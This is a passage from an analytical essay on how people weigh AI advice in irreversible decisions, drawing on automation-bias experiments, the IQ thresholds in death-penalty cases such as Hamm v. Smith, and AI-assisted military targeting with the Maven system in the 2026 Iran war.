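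The difference is much larger for an expert. Suppose the system is right 90 percent of the time, the expert is right 95 percent of the time, and they err independently. In 1,000 cases, only the system is right in 45 and only the expert is right in 95. When they disagree, the system is right only 32 percent of the time, so an expert who always defers to it because it is 90 percent accurate will be wrong in about two thirds of those cases.

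A similar difference explains much of why students appeared to ignore very good advice in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 27 master's students visual puzzles with eight possible answers and told them that the AI was about 76 percent accurate. The students were right 37 percent of the time on their own and 50 percent after seeing the AI's answer. The reported figures imply that when a student and the AI first disagreed, the AI was right on only 108 of 206 puzzles, or 52 percent. Always switching to its answer on those puzzles would have given the students 52 percent, compared with the 50 percent they achieved.

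The stated 76 percent was also a rough average for two models. One was right 88 percent of the time on a large test, and the other had solved 10 of 16 puzzles. Because every student heard the figure, the experiment doesn't show what difference the figure made. When the students went on to see an explanation of the AI's answer, their confidence rose but their accuracy didn't, which shows that confidence is a poor guide to whether advice has helped.

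### Radiologists and other professionals

Professionals' expertise in a task doesn't necessarily help them weigh an AI's prediction against their own judgment. Kovach and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz in which radiologists examined X-rays with an AI's predictions, such as a probability of pneumonia. On average, the predictions didn't improve the radiologists' performance. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own readings, although both depended partly on the same information.

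These two mistakes can offset each other. Suppose that 10 percent of patients have a disease, and a radiologist's reading, with a likelihood ratio of 9, raises one patient's probability to 50 percent. The AI's result, taken alone, also has a likelihood ratio of 9. A radiologist who treats it as independent evidence will go to 90 percent. If the AI has only picked up what the radiologist already saw, the correct probability is still 50 percent. A radiologist who treats the result as independent but underweights it, with an exponent of 0.5, multiplies the odds by only 3 and reaches 75 percent.

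A hospital that persuaded its radiologists to trust the AI more, without explaining how the AI's evidence overlapped with theirs, could therefore make them worse at judging such patients. A stated error rate doesn't measure this overlap, because two systems can have the same error rate even if one repeats the radiologist's mistakes and the other makes entirely different ones.

Other professionals have relied on AI too much. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues described earlier, clinicians chose the right treatment less often when they saw a wrong prediction than when they had no AI. Someone can give too little weight to predictions in general and still follow some wrong ones, so the two findings are compatible.

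People can also fail to learn from a system's record. Green and colleagues studied risk assessments for loans and for release before trial. According to a summary by He and colleagues, participants couldn't judge their own accuracy and didn't adjust their reliance to the accuracy they observed. In the speed-dating experiments, by contrast, a score after 20 predictions had a strong effect, possibly because participants saw their own score and the model's together and could easily compare them.

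### Random advice about whether to kill

The experiments closest to the subject of killing are in Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Participants played the part of a drone operator who had to tell enemies from civilians, and the researchers reminded them that mistakes could mean the suffering and death of children. Each of the 12 rounds went as follows:

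1. Eight greyscale images of places flashed by, each for 650 milliseconds. Four carried a symbol for enemies and four a symbol for civilians.
2. One of the images came back without its symbol. The participant had to say whether it had shown enemies or civilians, and how confident they were.
3. A robot gave its own opinion, which agreed with the participant half the time and disagreed half the time, at random.
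4. The participant could change their answer and rated their confidence again.
5. The participant decided whether to fire a missile or withdraw.

The robot introduced itself as fallible and stressed that the decision was the participant's. Participants did not learn during the task whether they or the robot had been right. In the first experiment, 135 people worked with either a life-sized humanoid robot or a projection of it. In the second, 423 people worked online with one of three virtual robots, ranging from an expressive humanoid to a machine that showed its opinion in a text box.

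| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before the robot's opinion | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed the decision on firing when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Participants would have been more accurate if they had ignored the robot. In the second experiment, they were less accurate than chance after it disagreed with them. The robot's appearance made little difference to how often people reversed their decisions. The rate was about the same for the physical robot and its projection, and in the second experiment it was 68 percent for the humanoid and 65 percent for the machine with the text box.

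When the robot agreed with people, they kept their answer about 98 percent of the time and became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale, although its agreement was random and gave no evidence that they were right. An institution that has an operator and an unreliable system confirm each other's answers could be falsely reassured in the same way.

These percentages include reversals both from civilian to enemy and from enemy to civilian, so they don't measure how often people chose to kill because of the robot's advice. People were less willing to change an identification from civilian to enemy than the reverse, which suggests some reluctance to kill even in a simulation. They were also somewhat less likely to abandon a correct identification than a wrong one, so they weren't following the robot blindly.

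People tended to change their answer when they were unsure of it. In the first experiment, those who kept their answer had an average initial confidence of 66, compared with 49 for those who switched to the robot's answer. After switching, their average confidence was 48, so they were no surer of the robot's answer than they had been of their own when they had to decide whether to fire.

Holbrook and colleagues gave participants no error rate for the robot, so the experiments can't show whether people would have ignored one. "Fallible" could describe a system that is wrong once in a thousand cases or half the time. Participants in the second experiment rated the robot's ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. If someone thinks they are right 60 percent of the time and the robot 80 percent, and that their errors are independent, they should expect the robot to be right in 73 percent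 of disagreements. Switching to the robot's answer would then be sensible, and their mistake would be overestimating the robot. Telling participants that its opinions were random might have helped a lot, because a stated accuracy of 50 percent would have been far below what they assumed.

### Why some studies find too little reliance and others too much

Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from differences in the quality of the advice. Someone who switches to the AI's answer in a random half of all disagreements will be right in half of them. This habit would count as automation neglect in the face experiment, where the AI was right in 69 percent of disagreements, but as automation bias in the first drone experiment, where people started with 72 percent accuracy and the advice was worthless.

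How much people appear to adjust also depends on what the researchers measure. Kovach and colleagues measured how far a probability moved, while Holbrook and colleagues counted changed decisions. The move from 45 to 53 percent is only a third of the change Bayes' rule implies, but it reverses the decision if that decision depends on which answer is more likely.

How often people follow an AI also depends on how confident they are in their own answer. Cohen and colleagues found that students who disagreed with the AI adopted its answer 82 percent of the time when they were least confident and 36 percent of the time when they were most confident. People will therefore tend to follow the AI often on tasks that leave them unsure, such as remembering a symbol that flashed by. Following the AI when unsure is useful only if people are unsure in the cases they get wrong.

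The same group can also rely on a system too much in some cases and too little in others. In another of Cohen and colleagues' experiments, 20 students answered law school admission questions with help from an AI whose answers were right six times in ten. They accepted only 62.5 percent of the right answers and corrected only 27.5 percent of the wrong ones. In He and colleagues' loan experiment, about half of the mistakes came from following bad advice and half from rejecting good advice. Telling such people to trust the system more or less would reduce one kind of mistake and increase the other.

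### What laboratory stakes can show

Yin and colleagues tested whether stakes matter by paying some participants 10 cents for each correct prediction. The payments made no significant difference to how much participants trusted the model. But the most anyone could earn this way was $4, and the researchers warn that life-or-death decisions might be different.

The drone experiments used a grave story instead of money to motivate participants, who said they took it seriously but knew nobody would die. They couldn't look for more evidence or ask a colleague, and they wouldn't have to answer for a mistake. Holbrook and colleagues say the task wasn't meant to resemble real targeting. Real stakes could make operators check more carefully or make them more eager to share responsibility with a machine, and none of these experiments shows which effect is stronger. The 58 percent is therefore not an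 estimate of how often a real officer would defer to the machine.

The two experiments are better evidence against the general assumption that people with the final say will notice when advice is worthless. Hundreds of participants had the final say and failed to notice. Trained officers might do better, but an army that relies on them to notice should test whether they do, for example by mixing deliberately wrong recommendations into exercises and counting how many the officers reject.

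The speed-dating experiments also gave people feedback that real irreversible decisions may not. The model's observed accuracy influenced people more than its stated accuracy did, and low observed accuracy made them more sceptical. When an action destroys the evidence of a mistake, as withdrawing life support does, people may never see the errors that would make them sceptical, and they may grow to trust the system more, whatever its true error rate.

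## Should the line be a number or a judgement of the whole case?

An institution that is willing to take an irreversible action despite some doubt needs a way to say how much doubt is acceptable. It can set a number, use a phrase such as "near certainty", or ask someone to weigh all the evidence in each case. American courts have argued over this choice since 2002 in death-penalty cases that depend on IQ tests, whose average error is well known. Armed forces face the same choice with less time and know much less about their errors.

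### The error in an IQ score

In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the Constitution's ban on cruel and unusual punishments forbids executing people with an intellectual disability. It left the states to decide how to apply the rule. The usual definition of intellectual disability has three parts: very low intellectual functioning, serious difficulty in coping with everyday life, and onset before adulthood. The usual cutoff for the first part is an IQ of about 70, which is two standard deviations below the average of 100.

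The standard error of measurement (SEM) describes how much one person's score would vary over many equivalent tests:

SEM = standard deviation × √(1 − reliability)

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. If reliability is 0.96, the SEM is 15 × √0.04, or 3 points. About 68 percent of a person's scores would fall within 3 points of their true IQ, which is the average they would get over endless retests, and about 95 percent within 6 points. The SEM is an average, because test makers calculate it for whole age groups.

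In *Hall v. Florida* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the case of Freddie Lee Hall, a death row prisoner with an IQ score of 71. Florida's courts refused to consider any other evidence of intellectual disability unless a prisoner had scored 70 or less. The Court ruled this unconstitutional by five votes to four. The majority explained that a score of 71 generally reflects a range from 66 to 76 with 95 percent confidence. A prisoner whose score falls within the test's margin of error must therefore be allowed to present other evidence, such as school records and testimony about daily life.

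That range implies an SEM of 2.5. Someone whose true IQ is exactly 70 would then score above 70 half the time, and someone whose true IQ is 68 would do so 21 percent of the time. With a cut-off of 75, these chances fall to about 2 percent and 0.3 percent. Hall didn't challenge the states that use a cut-off of 75 or more. The ruling works much like deferral, because courts can use a number to decide the clear cases but have to look at the whole person in the others.

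### Five scores for one man

In *Hamm v. Smith* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how to treat several IQ scores for the same person. An Alabama jury convicted Joseph Clifton Smith of a murder committed in 1997, and a judge sentenced him to death. Over about 35 years he scored 75, 74, 72, 78 and 74. The psychologist who measured the 72 testified that Smith's IQ could be anywhere from 69 to 75. That range extends one standard error of measurement (SEM) either side of 72, so it has 68 percent confidence rather than 95 percent.

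A federal district court called this a close case. After looking at Smith's school records, other psychological tests and testimony about his life, it found that he was intellectually disabled, and an appeals court agreed. The Supreme Court took up Alabama's appeal but dismissed it on 21 May 2026 without ruling on the question, so the lower courts' decisions stand. Alabama Political Reporter's *Supreme Court rejects Alabama death penalty IQ case* reports that Smith is expected to receive life imprisonment without parole.

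Alabama argued that courts must combine the scores, and suggested several ways to do it. Smith's median score is 74, his average is 74.6 and his highest is 78. If every test has a standard error of measurement of 3, the 95 percent ranges for his five scores all overlap between about 72 and 78. All of these results are above 70.

Averaging reduces error only if the tests err independently. The *Hall* opinion warned that a flaw in a test, or in the way examiners give it, can produce similar wrong scores again and again. The table shows how much this matters for Smith. The last column assumes that every true IQ was about equally likely before the tests:

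| Estimate | 95% interval | Chance that true IQ is 70 or below |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score alone (72) | 66 to 78 | 25% |
| Average, errors independent | 72 to 77 | 0.03% |
| Average, half the error variance shared | 70 to 79 | 2.4% |
| Average, all error shared | 69 to 80 | 6% |

Alabama also suggested a composite score, which isn't the same as an average. Few people do badly on five tests in a row, so someone who does ranks lower in the population than their average suggests. For k tests with an average correlation of r,

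composite = 100 + (sum of the differences from 100) / √(k + k(k − 1)r)

Smith's differences from 100 add up to −127. If the correlation between tests is 0.9 and the errors are independent, his composite is 73.5, with a 95 percent interval from about 71 to 76. If the correlation is 0.8, the composite is 72.3 and the interval goes down to about 69. Justice Samuel Alito, who dissented from the dismissal, called composites mathematically rigorous and wrote that courts may reject a claim unless the interval reaches 70 or below. Under that standard, a court could reject Smith's claim if the correlation is 0.9 but not if it is 0.8.

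### The argument for weighing everything

No expert at Smith's hearing had calculated a composite score, which Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, gave as a main reason for the dismissal. None of the experts had used an average, a median or an overlap of ranges either, and Alabama had not asked the lower courts to require any of these methods. Alabama accepted that experts have no agreed way to combine scores. Sotomayor saw no sign that any state legislature, state court or federal appeals court had adopted the rule Alabama now wanted.

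Sotomayor also argued that the district court had done what clinicians do. According to a handbook from the American Psychological Association, clinicians may benefit from looking at the 95 percent interval for each score and using clinical judgement to interpret the whole set of scores. Under the profession's diagnostic manual, someone with an IQ above 70 can have such severe problems in daily life that they function like a person with a lower score. In Sotomayor's view, the legal question is whether Smith has a condition, and the IQ scores are only part of the evidence.

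One statistical argument in the opinion is weaker. Sotomayor cites an association of disability specialists, which said that a person's true IQ may be even lower than a group of scores near the cut-off because of regression to the mean. Regression to the mean normally moves the best estimate up towards 100, though in Smith's case by only about 0.2 points. The way composite scores work is a better reason for the specialists' claim.

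### The argument for a number

Alito's best argument is about the burden of proof. Alabama requires a prisoner to show that he is more likely than not to have an intellectual disability, and its definition mentions an IQ of 70 or below. The appeals court had said that Smith's IQ "could be" that low, not that it probably was. The calculations above support Alito, because even if all the tests shared the same error, the scores alone give only a 6 percent chance that Smith's IQ is 70 or below.

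Evidence about Smith's life could raise that chance from 2.4 percent to 50 percent only if it were about 41 times as common among people with a true IQ of 70 or below as among people with a higher one. Trouble with buying groceries or keeping a bank account, which the district court considered, is probably not such strong evidence of a low IQ, especially for a man who tested at an eleventh-grade reading level. Sotomayor's position doesn't require strong evidence about his IQ, because the same trouble is direct evidence of the condition. The two justices disagree mainly about what Smith had to prove.

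Alito also objected to relying on the lower end of the lowest score's error range, as the appeals court had done in an earlier opinion. Suppose a student took a test every year and scored 100 five times, in the 90s five times, in the 80s once and 71 once. The 71 is almost certainly a fluke, but under that approach it would be enough for the claim to continue. Alito added that higher scores are usually more accurate, because anxiety, tiredness and lack of effort all lower a score. This is only partly right, since the *Hall* opinion also lists practice and lucky guesses as sources of error, and both can raise a score.

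Alito also relies on *Moore v. Texas* (2017), in which the Supreme Court stopped Texas from using a prisoner's possible depression on the day of the test to argue that his true IQ was in the upper part of the range. Alito reasoned that courts therefore can't use facts about Smith's life to place him in the lower part. This treats both sides alike, but it is too strict statistically, because under Bayes' rule relevant evidence can move an estimate in either direction.

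Alito feared that without clear rules about IQ, a prisoner's life would depend on which expert a judge believes. Both lower courts had said that Smith's case largely depended on this. Sotomayor replied that one method Alito approved, in which an expert judges the "central tendency" of the scores, depends on experts just as much. Justice Clarence Thomas joined Alito's whole opinion and separately called for the Court to overrule *Atkins*. Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Neil Gorsuch joined the parts where Alito called for guidance, but not the part where he criticised how the lower courts had analysed Smith's scores.

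### Doubt about a target

The laws of war set the required level of certainty in words instead of numbers. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt. It has a similar rule for buildings such as schools and houses, and it requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. It doesn't specify how much doubt is enough. If any doubt at all counted, armies could hardly ever attack a person. When Britain ratified the treaty, it declared that the rule covers only substantial doubt that remains after a proper assessment. The United States has not ratified the treaty, but a 2023 revision of the Pentagon's law-of-war manual instructs commanders to presume that people are protected unless the available information indicates that they are lawful targets. "Indicates" could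 mean anything from slightly more likely than not to almost certain.

American policy has at times been stricter. For strikes outside areas of active hostilities, the Obama administration in 2013 required "near certainty" that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The first Trump administration lowered the standard for the target's presence to "reasonable certainty" in 2017, and the Biden administration restored "near certainty" in 2022. The second Trump administration reportedly loosened the rules again in 2025.

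None of these phrases came with a percentage. If 1,000 strikes each just met the standard, about 40 more would hit the wrong target if "near certainty" meant 95 percent rather than 99.

### Maven and the war with Iran

Congress is now considering rules for a much faster kind of targeting. The United States and Israel began a bombing campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces used the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines satellite images, drone video and other data into a prioritised list of targets. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that the military selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as it could process before Maven. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the region, confirmed that they use AI but said in a statement broadcast by Democracy Now! that humans will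 always make the final decision on what to shoot.

Reported figures suggest that this may leave little time for each target. According to Tech Brew's *The automated war machine goes into hyperdrive*, AI lets about 20 people do target identification that took 2,000 analysts during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If 20 people working 12-hour shifts handled 1,000 targets in a day, each target got about 14 minutes of one person's time, though lawyers and commanders may have added more. Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a book on Maven, told GZERO Media (2026) that language models have since raised the system's capacity from about 1,000 to 5,000 targets a day. The same staff would then have less than 3 minutes per target.

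Maven's published accuracy figures are not much help in judging these strikes, because none of them describes the system as the military used it in Iran, and it may well have improved. Just Security reports that in early testing Maven correctly identified tanks 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and that its accuracy fell to 30 percent in snow. Tech Brew gives the same two percentages for objects in general, as of 2024. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that an older algorithm from the same programme reached about 80 percent in its first week of combat trials.

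They also leave out the false positive rate, which matters more for a wrongful strike. Suppose 1 percent of the objects in a set of images are tanks and the system finds 60 percent of them. If the false positive rate is 0.1 percent, 86 percent of the objects it flags as tanks are tanks, but if the rate is 1 percent, only 38 percent are.

### When the system recognises the object correctly

A strike can hit the wrong people even if the software recognises everything correctly. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), published by the monitoring group Airwars, describes an attack in Syria in 2019, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in a strike that killed two men and maimed a third. The software correctly detected a vehicle, but who was in it is disputed. The survivor said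 they were farm workers on their way home, and the American military rejected his claim.

Errors in stored data are another type. On the first day of the war with Iran, an American cruise missile hit an elementary school in Minab. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* that at least 168 people died, more than 100 of them children under 12, according to UN and Iranian officials. The school was less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guards naval base. Satellite images show that the building was inside the base's perimeter until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016. A system could recognise the building correctly and still list it as military if its records predated the wall.

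Nobody has publicly blamed the Minab strike on AI. A Just Security article cites reports that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence. If they did, the strike was also a failure of human review. The Pentagon had not published the results of its investigation when the article appeared in the summer.

Separating these errors shows where improvement would help most. Suppose that recognition is wrong for 1 percent of targets, that records are out of date for another 3 percent, and that reviewers catch half of all mistakes. About 2 percent of strikes then hit the wrong target. Halving the recognition errors lowers that rate to 1.75 percent, while halving the record errors lowers it to 1.25 percent. If reviewers have so little time that they catch nothing, the rate rises to 4 percent.

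Witnesses told Congress at a hearing on 16 September that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. Votel, a retired officer, told Task & Purpose (2026) that AI should help select targets because it can search huge amounts of data much faster than people can. That could also help commanders notice civilians. However, Shabibi's analysis of Maven's early use in Somalia found no evidence that the system reduced civilian harm. The number of strikes Maven supported is still classified, so the analysis can't isolate its effect.

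### Consistency

A fixed number is a less consistent rule than it looks, because people still have to decide how to apply it. Smith scored 74 on the test that Alabama's own expert gave him. The 95 percent interval for that score starts at 70 and the 90 percent interval starts at 71, and *Hall* doesn't say which confidence level courts must use. Two judges who accept the same cut-off can therefore disagree about whether this score alone rules out a disability.

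Whole-case judgement varies more, and it isn't always more merciful. Before *Atkins*, a Florida judge found substantial evidence that Hall had been intellectually disabled all his life, weighed it with everything else, and sentenced him to death. *Atkins* replaced that weighing with a rule that no intellectually disabled person may be executed, however terrible the crime. A phrase like "near certainty" leaves nearly as much room for variation, because each commander can take it to mean a different probability.

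### Openness to challenge

A number is easy to challenge if both sides can see how it was produced. Smith's lawyers and Alabama's argued from the same five scores, and each side's expert gave him a new test. The district court gave written reasons for its broader judgement, so that was also open to challenge, but an appeals court can overturn findings of fact only if they are clearly wrong. Smith was able to contest his sentence for more than twenty years only because Alabama had not carried it out.

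The people an army targets get no hearing, and even a later investigation may lack basic facts. When asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, the Pentagon said it could not determine whether AI had been used, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*. Investigators need a record of what the system recommended, which data it used and what the reviewer checked before a stricter number or a better-worded standard could help them. One of the Senate bills that Just Security describes would require the military to keep records of targeting decisions.

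### Ease of evasion

People can get around a numerical cut-off by choosing which results count. Hall had taken nine IQ tests, with scores from 60 to 80. The sentencing court excluded the two scores below 70 for evidentiary reasons, and without them he couldn't meet Florida's cut-off. Prisoners have an incentive to score low, because a low score can save their lives.

A bill by Senator Elissa Slotkin has a similar weakness. It would let the Pentagon waive a ban on certain autonomous weapons in extraordinary circumstances if their error rate is no higher than that of trained human operators. Suppose operators are right 84 percent of the time in any weather, and a system is right 90 percent of the time in clear weather and 30 percent in snow. If 5 percent of the test images show snow, the system scores 87 percent and passes. In a winter campaign where half the images show snow, it would be right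 only 60 percent of the time. The rule would be much harder to evade if it required the system to match operators in each set of conditions and to match them separately on false positives.

Verbal standards are easier to weaken, since officials can reinterpret a phrase without changing it. They can also change whether it applies. The "near certainty" policy, for example, covered only places outside areas of active hostilities. Tsotniashvili, quoted by Small Wars Journal (2026), warned that the executive branch can reinterpret, waive or quietly revise Pentagon directives without asking Congress. A law would be harder to change, but its wording can be just as loose. The Senate's draft of the annual defence bill, as Just Security described it in the summer, requires "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". It defines this partly as the ability to supervise and stop a system, which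 an operator with 3 minutes per target might technically have.

Whole-case judgement can become a formality in the same way if nobody protects the time it takes. A rule about procedure may therefore be more useful than a rule about certainty, because an auditor can check whether someone followed it. A House bill described in Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) would make commanders verify AI-generated targets with a source that doesn't use AI. This check helps much only if the second source is unlikely to contain the same mistake. For example, a paper map from 2012 doesn't use AI, but it would still have shown the school in Minab as part of the naval base.
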